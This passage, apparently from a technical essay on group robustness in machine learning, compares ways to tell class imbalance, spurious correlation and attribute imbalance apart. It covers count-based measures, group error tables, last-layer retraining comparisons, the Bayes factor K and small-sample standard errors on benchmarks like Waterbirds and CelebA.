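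$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},\qquad I(A;Y)=\sum_{y,a}P(y,a)\log\frac{P(y,a)}{P(y)\,P(a)}.$$

The mutual information $I(A;Y)$ is the average amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the class. The normalised value is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

In CelebA, 14.9% of the training images show blond people, which gives a class entropy of 0.61 bits. With two classes this is also the normalised value, because $\log_2 2=1$. The entropy of gender is 0.98 bits and the mutual information is 0.084 bits, so the normalised mutual information is $2\times0.084/(0.61+0.98)=0.11$. For the four-group version of CivilComments, the entropies are 0.51 and 0.97 bits and the mutual information is 0.012 bits, which gives 0.017. (Yang and colleagues print mutual information in nats and entropies in bits, so anyone who recombines their figures has to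 convert one of them first.)

The table adds three more of their datasets and compares these measures with the log odds ratio. The CXRMultisite task is to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays from two collections. By construction, 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one collection and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Fewer than 2% of the images show pneumonia. The last two columns follow from the group counts or, for CXRMultisite, from these percentages. All entropies and mutual informations are normalised.

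| Dataset | Class entropy | Attribute entropy | Mutual information | Mutual information after class balancing | Log odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 5.88 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 4.39 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 2.73 |
| MultiNLI (log odds ratio for entailment against contradiction) | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2.15 |
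| CivilComments (four groups) | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

Mutual information depends on how frequent the classes are. It is nearly the same for CXRMultisite and CelebA, although their odds ratios are 81 and 15. Pneumonia is so rare in CXRMultisite that there is little uncertainty about the class for knowledge of the collection to remove. Once the classes are balanced, mutual information for CXRMultisite rises to 0.53. Cramér's V also depends on class frequency, and is 0.32 for CXRMultisite and 0.31 for CelebA.

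On CelebA, the log odds ratio stays at 2.73 after class balancing because the class weights cancel. Normalised mutual information nearly doubles, which could be misread as a sign that balancing made the correlation stronger.

Mutual information is still useful because it measures how much the attribute helps predict the class over the whole dataset, which is close to what ERM gains by using the attribute. The log odds ratio measures how differently an ideal classifier treats two inputs with different attribute values, however rare those inputs are. In MultiNLI, the mutual information is only 0.04 because few pairs contain a negation word, but the log odds ratio is above 2, and those few pairs can still have low accuracy. The log odds ratio is therefore more relevant to worst-group accuracy.

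The log odds ratio compares only two classes and two attribute values at a time, and it is infinite if one of the four groups is empty. Its standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of $1/n$ over the four counts. If the smallest group in a held-out set has three examples, the standard error is at least 0.58.

### Counts ignore what the network can learn

A correlation in the counts does harm only if the network can detect the attribute. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't account for this, but they expect most attributes in their datasets, such as words and backgrounds, to be easy to infer.

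Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) make this a central objection in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They argue that the effect of a spurious correlation depends on how often the class and attribute occur together and how easily the model can learn each of them. Mutual information measures only how often they occur together. If random noise replaced every background in Waterbirds, the network would have no background to rely on. If noise replaced the birds instead, the network would rely on the background more than before. Mutual information would be unchanged in both cases. When Bell and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the images, mutual information stayed the same.

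They also built two datasets with exactly the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds places the birds on urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants contains photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the attribute. A linear classifier on pretrained features could tell animals from plants but did no better than chance at identifying the continent. All three datasets have a log odds ratio of 5.88, yet the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across the four groups was 15.6 points on Citybirds, 12.7 on Waterbirds and 6.5 on Animals vs. Plants.

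The objection also applies to the log odds ratio and to any other measure that uses only counts. Bell and colleagues instead propose a Bayes factor, which requires training a second model. Counts can rule out a spurious correlation, at least for labeled attributes, but they can't establish that a network uses one.

### What each cause does to the error table

The classifier's accuracy on each group gives more direct evidence. The table shows invented percentage accuracies for two classes and a binary attribute. Under class imbalance, class 1 is rare. Under spurious correlation, attribute value 1 usually accompanies class 1. Under attribute imbalance, attribute value 1 is rare in both classes.

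| Group | Class imbalance | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance and spurious correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Class 0, attribute 0 | 96 | 95 | 88 | 98 |
| Class 0, attribute 1 | 96 | 79 | 76 | 90 |
| Class 1, attribute 0 | 76 | 79 | 88 | 62 |
| Class 1, attribute 1 | 76 | 95 | 76 | 86 |

Class imbalance lowers accuracy for every group in the rare class and leaves little or no gap between groups within a class. A spurious correlation creates a gap within each class, but in opposite directions, so examples with attribute value 0 do better in class 0 and those with value 1 do better in class 1. Attribute imbalance also creates gaps within classes, but examples with the rare attribute value do worse in both.

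The last column combines class imbalance and spurious correlation, as in CelebA. We can separate their effects by starting from the average of the four groups, which is 84%. Class 0 averages 94%, while class 1 averages 74%, 10 points below the overall average. Within class 1, examples with attribute 0 are another 12 points lower, which gives the worst group's 62%. In class 0, examples with attribute 0 do better than those with attribute 1 (98% against 90%). This reversal suggests a spurious correlation rather than attribute imbalance.

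### Separating thresholds from feature quality

Gaps in percentage points can mislead near 100%, where accuracy has little room to rise. In the last column, the gap is 8 points within class 0 and 24 within class 1, although the same correlation produced both. Averaging the two gaps would make attribute 0 look harder in general, as if the problem were attribute imbalance.

A conversion from signal detection theory avoids this problem. Suppose that the classifier's scores are normally distributed within each group, with the same spread. Let $z_{ya}$ be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the accuracy of class $y$ with attribute $a$, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. For each attribute value, calculate

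$$s_a=\frac{z_{0a}+z_{1a}}{2},\qquad t_a=\frac{z_{0a}-z_{1a}}{2}.$$

The separation $s_a$ shows how well the scores distinguish the classes among inputs with attribute $a$. The threshold $t_a$ shows how far the decision boundary is from the midpoint between them, with positive values counting against class 1. The invented tables then become:

| Cause | Separation, attribute 0 | Separation, attribute 1 | Threshold, attribute 0 | Threshold, attribute 1 |
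|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Class imbalance | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Attribute imbalance | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance and spurious correlation | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the combined case, class imbalance produces the average threshold of 0.5, and the spurious correlation produces the deviations of 0.4 on either side. The separations are equal, so attribute 0 only appeared harder because of the percentage scale.

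In the table, attribute imbalance lowers the separation but leaves the thresholds unchanged. Separation depends mostly on the features, so attribute imbalance needs a different remedy. Yang and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they balanced classifier training and feature training separately. Balancing classifier training gave average gains over ERM of 11.9 on datasets where the main shift was class imbalance, 8.1 where it was spurious correlation and 0.0 where it was attribute imbalance. Balancing feature training gave an average gain of 1.1 under attribute imbalance and slightly lowered accuracy under the other two. Many of their datasets mix several shifts, so these averages only roughly isolate each cause.

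### A published error table

Papers on group robustness usually publish only average and worst-group accuracy, which isn't enough to test these patterns. Ye, Zheng and Zhang's *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) is an exception. They trained a small network to tell handwritten 1s from 8s, after colouring most of the 1s red and most of the 8s green.

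| Group | Training examples | ERM accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red 1s | 6,398 | 100.0% |
| Green 1s | 344 | 82.8% |
| Red 8s | 325 | 3.7% |
| Green 8s | 5,526 | 100.0% |

The log odds ratio is 5.76, and the favoured colour reverses between the digits, as expected under a spurious correlation. (The paper describes the colour as matching the digit in 90% of the training examples, but its counts imply about 95%.)

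The two digits also differ by about 40 points in average accuracy, but class imbalance can explain very little of this because the classes are almost the same size, at 1.15 to 1. The network may have found 8s harder to recognise than 1s, or it may have learned to treat red as stronger evidence than green. A difference in accuracy between classes is therefore evidence of class imbalance only if the class counts are also unequal. The percentages don't show how far each threshold has moved, because an accuracy of exactly 100% has no finite $z$. Ye and colleagues give a single figure for each group, so it's unclear how much the 3.7% would vary between runs.

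### When a group is simply harder

A group can have low accuracy for reasons unrelated to its size. For example, blond men might have shorter hair, which would make the colour harder to see. Suppose three groups have 88% accuracy and the fourth, class 1 with attribute 0, has 62%. The conversion then gives attribute 0 a lower separation (0.7 instead of 1.2) and a threshold of 0.4. A mixture of attribute imbalance and spurious correlation could produce the same numbers.

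We can't tell which explanation is right from four accuracies. Changing the attribute while keeping everything else the same gives better evidence. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey, most of the worst group's errors disappeared, so those errors didn't happen because the birds were hard to recognize. This test is much harder to run for gender in portraits, because it is difficult to remove gender without also changing the hair.

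Accuracy measured on a small group has more sampling error. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 50% for that group has a standard error of 3.7 points from the choice of pictures alone. A within-class gap of five points would not be convincing, but a gap of 40 points would be.

### Moving the threshold

If class imbalance is the only problem, a single shift of the decision threshold should fix accuracy on the rare class for both attribute values. Testing this requires only the existing network's scores and some validation data with group labels.

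1. For each validation example, subtract the score for class 0 from the score for class 1.
2. Try a range of thresholds for this difference, and record the accuracy of every group at each one.
3. Find the single threshold with the highest worst-group accuracy.
4. Repeat the search separately for each attribute value, and compare the thresholds. Measure the final accuracies on new data, since a threshold chosen on a few examples may fit them by chance.

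The separate thresholds for the two attribute values should agree under both class imbalance and attribute imbalance, but under attribute imbalance the model will remain less accurate on inputs with the rare value in both classes. The thresholds should differ under a spurious correlation, because inputs with one attribute value need a larger correction than inputs with the other.

In the invented example with both class imbalance and spurious correlation, the best single shift raises the worst group from 62% to 79%. Using a separate shift for each attribute value raises all four groups to 88%. The single shift falls nine points short because it applies one threshold to two attribute values that need different ones.

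The same calculation for the idealised CelebA classifier shows that the test is easy to misread. An image of a man needs a correction of 3.88 towards "blond", and an image of a woman needs 1.14. A single shift halfway between them, 2.51, raises accuracy on blond men from 17% to 62%, compared with 47% from class balancing, which shifts the threshold by only 1.74. But the larger shift also lowers accuracy on non-blond women to 62%, so a large improvement from one threshold doesn't single out class imbalance as the cause. The informative measure is how far accuracy at the best single threshold falls short of the 84% that separate corrections for men and women would achieve.

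*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) shows a similar pattern when it rescales the class scores of a trained network without retraining it. In one comparison, using the same scaling factors for all inputs raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 76.3% to 81.6%. Letting the factors vary between inputs raised it to 89.3%, while average accuracy fell from 97.2% to 94.1%. The additional gain of nearly eight points suggests that different inputs needed different corrections, although scaling isn't identical to shifting a threshold.

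The paper acknowledges that this procedure changes only the predictions, so it can't remove a bias from the features. It suggests that retraining methods may also adjust the predictions without learning unbiased features. If so, a higher worst-group accuracy after retraining is weak evidence that the network has stopped using the attribute.

### The spread of the features

The network's features provide one more measurement. LaBonte and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, compared how widely the features of each group were spread after training with balanced classes. For group $g$, with $n_g$ examples and average feature vector $\bar\phi_g$, the covariance matrix is

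$$\Sigma_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\big(\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi_g\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi_g\big)^{\top}.$$

Its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1(\Sigma_g)$, also known as its spectral norm, is the variance along the direction in which the group is most spread out. For each class, they divided the value for the minority group by the value for the majority group:

$$\rho_y=\frac{\lambda_1(\Sigma_{\text{minority in }y})}{\lambda_1(\Sigma_{\text{majority in }y})}.$$

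They trained each network three times, using a 15-million-parameter ConvNeXt-V2 for Waterbirds and CelebA and a 29-million-parameter BERT for CivilComments and MultiNLI. The ratio was at least 1 for every class in every run, except the non-blond class of CelebA in one run. That exception is unsurprising because the two groups in that class are almost equal in size.

The pattern holds only within classes. In CivilComments, toxic comments that mention an identity are the majority of their class, and non-toxic comments that mention one are a minority of theirs, yet the toxic group's features had the larger spectral norm. In every dataset, the group with the largest norm was a minority group, though not necessarily the one with the lowest accuracy.

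LaBonte and colleagues also checked whether the class with the largest ratio was the class with the largest accuracy gap between its majority and minority groups. The two matched in all three runs on both CelebA and CivilComments, in two of three on Waterbirds, and in one of three on MultiNLI. Nine matches out of twelve is more than the five or six expected from guessing. But runs on the same dataset aren't independent, so the evidence is closer to four cases than twelve.

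A wider spread could cause errors. If a group's average score is 1.2 standard deviations from the decision boundary, its accuracy is 88%, and doubling the variance lowers that to 80%. But this happens only if the extra spread is in the direction the last layer uses, and $\lambda_1$ may measure spread in a direction the classifier ignores. A more direct measure would be the variance of the scores, $w^{\top}\Sigma_g w$, where $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

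Small samples can also inflate the ratio. The largest eigenvalue of a sample covariance matrix tends to be too high when there are few examples and many features. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water. If 640 features were independent and had equal variance, the largest estimated eigenvalue would be about 19 times the true one for waterbirds on land and about 3 times for those on water, so the ratio would be about 6 even if the two groups had identical distributions. The error is smaller for real features, which vary mostly along a few directions, and is negligible in CivilComments, where every group has more than 12,000 examples. A fair comparison on Waterbirds would first reduce both groups to the same number of images.

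A spurious correlation, an attribute imbalance or a naturally varied group could each produce a difference in spread, so even a reliable difference would not be enough to identify the cause.

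## Can retraining itself serve as the test?

Retraining a last layer takes so little computation that we can use it to diagnose a failure as well as to repair one. We fit several last layers to the same features, weight the examples differently each time, and compare the resulting accuracies. Class weights remove the class frequency term from the log-odds, and group weights also remove the attribute term, so the gain from each step is a rough estimate of how much that term lowered accuracy. This diagnosis needs group labels for both the held-out data and the test data.

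### Four classifiers on the same features

Freeze the feature extractor and set aside held-out data with the same group proportions as the training set. Then measure every group's accuracy with each of these classifiers:

1. the original network, with the last layer it got from ordinary training
2. a new last layer, fitted to the held-out data with equal weight on every example
3. a new last layer with weight $1/n_y$ on each example, where $n_y$ is the number of held-out examples in its class
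4. a new last layer with weight $1/n_{ya}$ on each example, where $n_{ya}$ is the number of held-out examples in its group.

The unbalanced layer is a control. Hill and colleagues found that unbalanced retraining never clearly beat ERM when the held-out data had the training set's proportions. If the unbalanced layer does much better or worse than the original classifier, something other than the balance has changed, such as the group proportions or the strength of the regularisation.

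The gain from unbalanced to class-balanced retraining estimates how much of the failure comes from class frequency, and the further gain from group-balanced retraining estimates how much comes from the spurious attribute. Errors that remain in a group after group balancing suggest that the features separate the classes poorly in that group, that the group is hard to classify or badly labelled, or that there were too few held-out examples.

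Weighting suits this test better than subsetting because it trains all three new layers on the same examples. On CelebA, group subsetting would cut a held-out set of 9,934 pictures to about 364, and the last comparison would mix the effects of balance and lost data. But weights stop mattering once a layer fits every example perfectly, so all three layers need the same penalty on large coefficients. The example weights should also add up to the same total each time.

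### A worked example

LaBonte and colleagues used nearly this design on CelebA, although they balanced the classes by upsampling. The last two columns give each accuracy in standard deviations, converted as in the previous section, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1.

| Classifier | Worst-group accuracy | Gain (points) | In standard deviations | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original (ERM) | 44.1% | | −0.15 | |
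| Unbalanced retraining | 41.9% | −2.2 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Class-balanced retraining | 73.7% | +31.8 | 0.63 | +0.84 |
| Group-balanced retraining | 87.0% | +13.3 | 1.13 | +0.49 |

Unbalanced retraining changed little, as expected. Class balancing then added 32 points and group balancing another 13, leaving the worst group with an error rate of 13%. A reasonable reading is that CelebA has both class imbalance and a spurious correlation, and that class imbalance accounts for more than half of what a new last layer can correct.

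This split is only a practical guide, partly because it depends on which correction comes first. Suppose that class frequency and the attribute each move the threshold by one standard deviation against a group, and that the group would have 98% accuracy without either shift. Its accuracy is 84% with one shift and 50% with both. If class balancing comes first, it adds 34 points, and correcting for the attribute then adds 14. In the opposite order, the attribute correction adds 34 points and class balancing adds 14.

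Measuring the gains in standard deviations removes this effect if the scores are roughly normal. In the CelebA table, this lowers the class part from 71% of the total gain to 63%. As another check, we can fit a fifth layer with weight $n_y/n_{ya}$, which balances the attribute within each class but keeps the original class sizes. We can then measure the gain from each correction when it is applied first and when it is applied second, and average the two.

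The worst group can also change from one classifier to the next. If the earlier example with one normally distributed core feature uses the Waterbirds training counts, class balancing raises accuracy on waterbirds on land from 14% to 32% but lowers it on landbirds on water from 55% to 32%. Worst-group accuracy rises by 18 points even though one of the two minority groups does worse. Comparing each group's accuracy across all four classifiers is therefore better than comparing only the minimum.

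### Balanced classifiers and balanced features

The four classifiers share the same features, so comparing them can't show whether better features would help. Yang and colleagues tested this by balancing feature learning and classifier training separately, using both balanced sampling and reweighting. The table lists all their average gains.

| Gain in worst-group accuracy over ERM (points) | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
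|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced classifier | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Balanced features | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |

The gain of 8.1 points under spurious correlation would conflict with the claim that class balancing leaves a spurious correlation in place only if the retraining data were balanced by class rather than by group. The paper describes balancing groups, or classes where attributes were unavailable, but doesn't specify which applies to these averages. However, attributes are unknown in its default setting, which implies that classes were balanced.

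Their results for individual datasets support this. The table shows the gains from cRT, which retrains the classifier with balanced sampling. I assumed that the spurious correlation datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures in which the attribute is whether the background is indoors or outdoors.

| Dataset | Class ratio | Gain with balanced classes | Gain with balanced groups |
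|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 3.3 to 1 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| CelebA | 5.7 to 1 | 12.0 | 24.6 |
| MetaShift | 1.3 to 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean | | 6.7 | 12.2 |

A version of cRT that uses weights instead of sampling has mean gains of 7.8 with balanced classes and 12.3 with balanced groups. The published 8.1 is much closer to the results for classes, so they probably balanced classes. (Adding CXRMultisite, which also has a strong spurious correlation, raises the class-balanced mean for cRT from 6.7 to 8.0.)

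The 8.1 points are then compatible with the main claim. All three datasets have a spurious correlation, but two also have unequal classes, and the gain was largest where the classes were most unequal. MetaShift has nearly equal classes and a stronger association between class and attribute than CelebA (a Cramér's V of 0.41 versus 0.31), and class balancing added only one point there. The MetaShift result is weak evidence on its own, because group balancing barely helped on that dataset either.

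Attribute imbalance leaves the threshold in the right place, so the four-step comparison would count the errors it causes as part of the remainder. The 1.1 gain from balanced features is small, and balancing may not be the best way to improve features.

Changing the pretraining had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Waterbirds classifiers from eleven sets of pretrained weights, with group labels available. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 39.6% to 82.7% for ERM and from 75.5% to 90.2% for DFR. Group-balanced retraining therefore removed much of the variation between the original classifiers. The remaining range of nearly 15 points probably reflects differences in the features, since the dataset and retraining method were the same.

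One way to examine the remainder is to repeat group-balanced retraining on features from another pretrained network. If accuracy on the worst group improves a lot, the problem was the first network's features. If several good networks fail on the same examples, those examples may be hard to classify or wrongly labelled.

### The Bayes factor K

Bell and colleagues also propose a test based on retraining, but they retrain the whole network. They compare an ERM model with one trained on reweighted data, and measure how well each predicts the labels of the worst test group:

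$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

Here $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the inputs and labels of that group. In the reweighted model $M_{\text{RW}}$, each training example has weight $N/N_{ya}$, the size of the training set divided by the size of the example's group. Both models start from the same pretrained network, ResNet-50 for images or BERT for text, and train until the validation loss converges.

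A high K means the spurious correlation makes the task much harder for ordinary training, and a K near zero means reweighting makes little difference. The published values are small enough that they are probably averages per example. If so, the K of 1.32 for Waterbirds means the reweighted model typically gives the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM model, and the K of 2.39 for CelebA means about 11 times as much. Unlike accuracy, K also changes when a model becomes more or less confident without changing its prediction.

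To check that K responds to the right things, Bell and colleagues altered the datasets in known ways:

- Strengthening the correlation between class and attribute raised K on both Waterbirds and CelebA.
- Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered K, because the background became less useful. A plain grey background had the same effect as complete noise, which matters because a network can memorise noise.
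- Background noise did not lower K when class and background were uncorrelated to begin with.
- Adding noise to the birds raised K, because the core feature became harder to use.

K also distinguished the two datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. It was 1.32 for Citybirds but only 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants, where the attribute is hard to detect.

The choice of reweighting method made little difference. Using group DRO for the second model gave values that correlated at 0.97 with the originals. Changing the learning rate or batch size of both models together gave correlations above 0.9, though the batch-size test omitted two datasets because training became unstable. A high correlation means that the datasets kept their relative positions, but the values themselves may still have shifted.

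K depends on accurate group labels. When Bell and colleagues flipped a growing share of the attribute labels, K became less able to detect the correlation. They also warn against comparing K between different kinds of model. The value of 1.00 for CivilComments comes from BERT, so it doesn't mean that the spurious correlation is weaker there than in Waterbirds.

Because K requires training whole networks, it can also be affected by the training problems that last-layer retraining avoids. K is −0.15 for MultiNLI, so the reweighted model predicted the worst group slightly less well than ERM did. Yet in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments on MultiNLI, group-balanced last-layer retraining beat class-balanced retraining by 6.1 points. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that training the whole network lowered K.

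### The same K from different causes

K can't distinguish class imbalance from spurious correlation, because group weights correct both at once. Either correction can improve the reweighted model's performance on the worst group and so raise K.

Waterbirds and CheXpert show how much this matters. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays. The task is to decide whether a patient has any abnormality, and the attribute combines race and gender. The classes are imbalanced by about 9 to 1 but have almost no association with the attribute (Cramér's V is 0.03, compared with 0.87 for Waterbirds). K is still almost identical for the two datasets, at 1.35 for CheXpert and 1.32 for Waterbirds.

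Yang and colleagues' results show that the two datasets need different corrections. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent after training the whole network.

| Training | Waterbirds | CheXpert |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 69.1 | 41.7 |
| Class resampling | 70.0 | 74.3 |
| Class reweighting | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| Group resampling | 77.7 | 75.3 |
| Group reweighting | 86.9 | 75.7 |

On CheXpert, class resampling raised worst-group accuracy by 32.6 points, and group balancing added very little. On Waterbirds, class resampling added 0.9 points, while group reweighting raised accuracy by almost 18 points over ERM.

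The results for class and group balancing aren't quite comparable, because Yang and colleagues chose the group-balanced models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, which inflates their scores, and the others by worst-class accuracy on the validation set. Under the more favourable rule, ERM reached 50.2% on CheXpert and stayed at 69.1% on Waterbirds. The difference in selection rules doesn't change the contrast between the datasets. If anything, it exaggerates the benefit of group balancing, and there was still hardly any benefit on CheXpert.

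A third model would make K more informative. Let $M_{\text{CB}}$ be a model trained with class weights $N/N_y$, and write $P(M)$ for the probability that a model gives to the labels of the worst group. Then K splits exactly into two parts:

$$K=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(M_{\text{CB}})}{P(M_{\text{ERM}})}}_{\text{class frequency}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(M_{\text{RW}})}{P(M_{\text{CB}})}}_{\text{attribute}}.$$

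The second part uses a class-reweighted model as the baseline instead of ERM. This split is inferred from the definition of K, and Bell and colleagues did not test it. The accuracies above suggest that most of CheXpert's K would fall into the first part and most of Waterbirds' K into the second. All three models must be scored on the same group, and the split still depends on the order in which the corrections are applied.

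The same calculation works for last layers fitted to frozen features, which takes much less compute than training whole networks and avoids most of the problems of doing so. The calculation would then be the four-step comparison with log-probabilities in place of accuracies.

The distinction also matters when using K to choose a method. Bell and colleagues recommend computing K for a new dataset and then using the method that works best on the benchmark with the closest K. For CheXpert, that benchmark was Citybirds, where group reweighting worked best. Group reweighting reached 74.0% on CheXpert, about the same as the 74.2% from the method with the best average over valid benchmarks. Choosing it did no harm because it also corrects class imbalance, but K did not show that class labels alone would have been nearly enough.

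### Held-out data with the wrong proportions

The four-step comparison can give the wrong answer if the held-out data has different group proportions from the training data. LaBonte and colleagues retrained on Waterbirds validation images, where the backgrounds are evenly split. The even split removed the spurious correlation in the unbalanced step, which raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 16 points over ERM. Class balancing then added 4.6 points, and group balancing added nothing. From those last two results alone, we would wrongly conclude that Waterbirds has a mild class imbalance and no spurious correlation.

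Yang and colleagues' results show the same effect. Without attribute labels, both cRT and DFR retrain the classifier with balanced classes, but cRT uses the training images and DFR uses the validation images. On Waterbirds, cRT reached 76.3% and DFR reached 89.0%.

Hill and colleagues avoid the problem by holding out 20% of the Waterbirds training set. This keeps the proportions but leaves only about 11 waterbirds on land for fitting the last layer. One can instead keep the validation images and weight each group by its training share divided by its validation share. This gives the validation data the training proportions without losing any images, and class or group weights can then be calculated from the weighted data.

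Group balancing may also fail because some groups have too few held-out examples. Balancing groups instead of classes lowered DFR's worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 71.7% on CheXpert, and from 38.0% to 23.7% on NICO++, an image dataset with 60 classes and six kinds of surroundings. Hill and colleagues suggest that DFR is likely to be an upper limit for last-layer retraining without group labels, but these results show that it isn't always one. A negative attribute part is therefore more likely to be a sign of too little data than of no spurious correlation.

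### Tuning with group labels

How the settings are chosen can change worst-group accuracy as much as balancing does. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for when to stop training against an ideal rule, which stops where worst-group accuracy on the test set is highest. Relative to that ideal, stopping at the best overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 30.9 points on CheXpert and 18.6 on CelebA. Stopping at the best worst-class accuracy lowered it by only 0.4 and 5.0 points.

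If we choose the original classifier by overall accuracy and the group-balanced one by worst-group accuracy, the gap between them includes the effect of the selection rule. Choosing every classifier by worst-group accuracy treats them equally, but it also lets the unbalanced and class-balanced layers benefit from group labels, so the part of the gap due to the attribute may look smaller than it is. Choosing by worst-class accuracy can similarly hide some of the part due to class frequency, because it favours settings that already do well on the rare class.

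The cleanest solution is to fix the penalty and the number of training steps in advance and use them for all the new layers. If tuning is unavoidable, the same rule should be used to tune every layer, and the final accuracies should be measured on data not used for tuning. It also helps to repeat the comparison with a weaker and a stronger penalty. If the split changes a lot, it reflects the fitting procedure more than the data.

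### Small test groups

For a group with $n$ test examples and accuracy $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set, an accuracy of 73.7% has a standard error of 3.3 points and a 95% interval from about 67% to 80%. Training more networks does not reduce this error, because every network is tested on the same 180 pictures. Yang and colleagues report 90.4% for DFR on CelebA, with a variation of 0.1 points between runs. This small variation shows that retraining is stable, but the standard error from the choice of pictures is still about 2.2 points.

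Fortunately, all four classifiers can use the same test pictures, so we can count how many predictions change from one classifier to the next. If $b$ pictures go from wrong to right and $c$ go from right to wrong, the gain is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose that group balancing corrects the predictions for 30 of the 180 blond men and introduces 6 new errors. The gain is 13.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.2, so it is clearly above zero. If it instead corrects 12 and introduces 3, the gain is 5 points, with a standard error of 2.1. That would be weaker evidence of an attribute effect, especially if the analyst chose blond men because they had the lowest accuracy of several groups.

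Worst groups can be much smaller than this. On NICO++, several methods had a worst-group accuracy of exactly 25.0%, 33.3% or 40.0% in every run, which suggests that the worst group had only a few test pictures. In a group of five, one picture changes the accuracy by 20 points, which is more than the attribute part in the CelebA example.

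## What can be done when the groups are not labelled?

Without group labels, an analyst can still estimate the effect of class imbalance by fitting the original, unbalanced and class-balanced classifiers from the four-step comparison and measuring each one's accuracy on every class. Group-balanced retraining and measuring each group's accuracy within a class both require attribute labels. When these are missing, several methods try to guess which examples belong to a minority group, usually from the mistakes of a trained network.

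### What worst-class accuracy shows

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any class. If a minority group makes up a share $m$ of its class, the accuracy of the class is

$$A_{\text{class}}=A_{\text{majority}}-m\,(A_{\text{majority}}-A_{\text{minority}}).$$

A gap within the class therefore lowers the class's accuracy only in proportion to $m$. Men make up 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set, so a 50-point accuracy gap between blond women and blond men lowers the accuracy of the blond class by 3 points.

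Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy can therefore mean choosing the wrong one. Suppose one network classifies 92% of blond women and 45% of blond men correctly, and another classifies 88% and 80% correctly. Their accuracies on the blond class are 89.2% and 87.5%. If both are more accurate on the non-blond class, the first network has the higher worst-class accuracy, even though its accuracy on its worst group is 35 points lower.

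Worst-class accuracy has worked better in practice than this example suggests. Yang and colleagues compared stopping rules and found that stopping by worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points lower than the ideal stopping point, averaged over six datasets. The gap was 2.7 points when stopping by the average of the class accuracies, 8.4 by the area under the ROC curve and 15.0 by overall accuracy.

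The loss under the worst-class rule was smallest on MIMICNotes (0.1 points) and largest on CelebA (5.0 points), where the rare class contains a small group. The CelebA figure is an average with a spread of 6.3 points, so some models lost much more.

### The errors of an early network

JTT, from the earlier comparison of balancing techniques, is the simplest way to guess the minority examples. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains one network for only $T$ steps, then trains a second on data that contains $\lambda$ copies of every example the first one got wrong and one copy of every other example.

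The method relies on the early network having learned the spurious attribute but not yet the exceptions to it. The error set is nearly empty if $T$ is too large, because the network has memorised the exceptions, and contains examples of every kind if $T$ is too small. On the four benchmarks, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM and closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

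These results depend on a validation set with group labels, which Liu and colleagues used to choose $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings. When Yang and colleagues tuned JTT by worst-class accuracy instead, it reached only 48.3% on CelebA, below ERM's 57.6%. Later papers usually quote 81.1%, which comes from tuning with group labels. The two studies differ in other ways, but a 33-point gap suggests that much of JTT's success on CelebA came from the labelled validation set.

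### Disagreement between two networks

LaBonte and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need to know whether a prediction is wrong. Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) works in four steps.

1. Train a network by ERM and save an early version of it.
2. Run both versions on held-out examples, which need no labels at this stage.
3. Select the $n$ examples on which the two versions' predicted probabilities differ most, and ask annotators for their classes.
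4. Starting from the existing last layer, continue training it on those examples, with the classes balanced.

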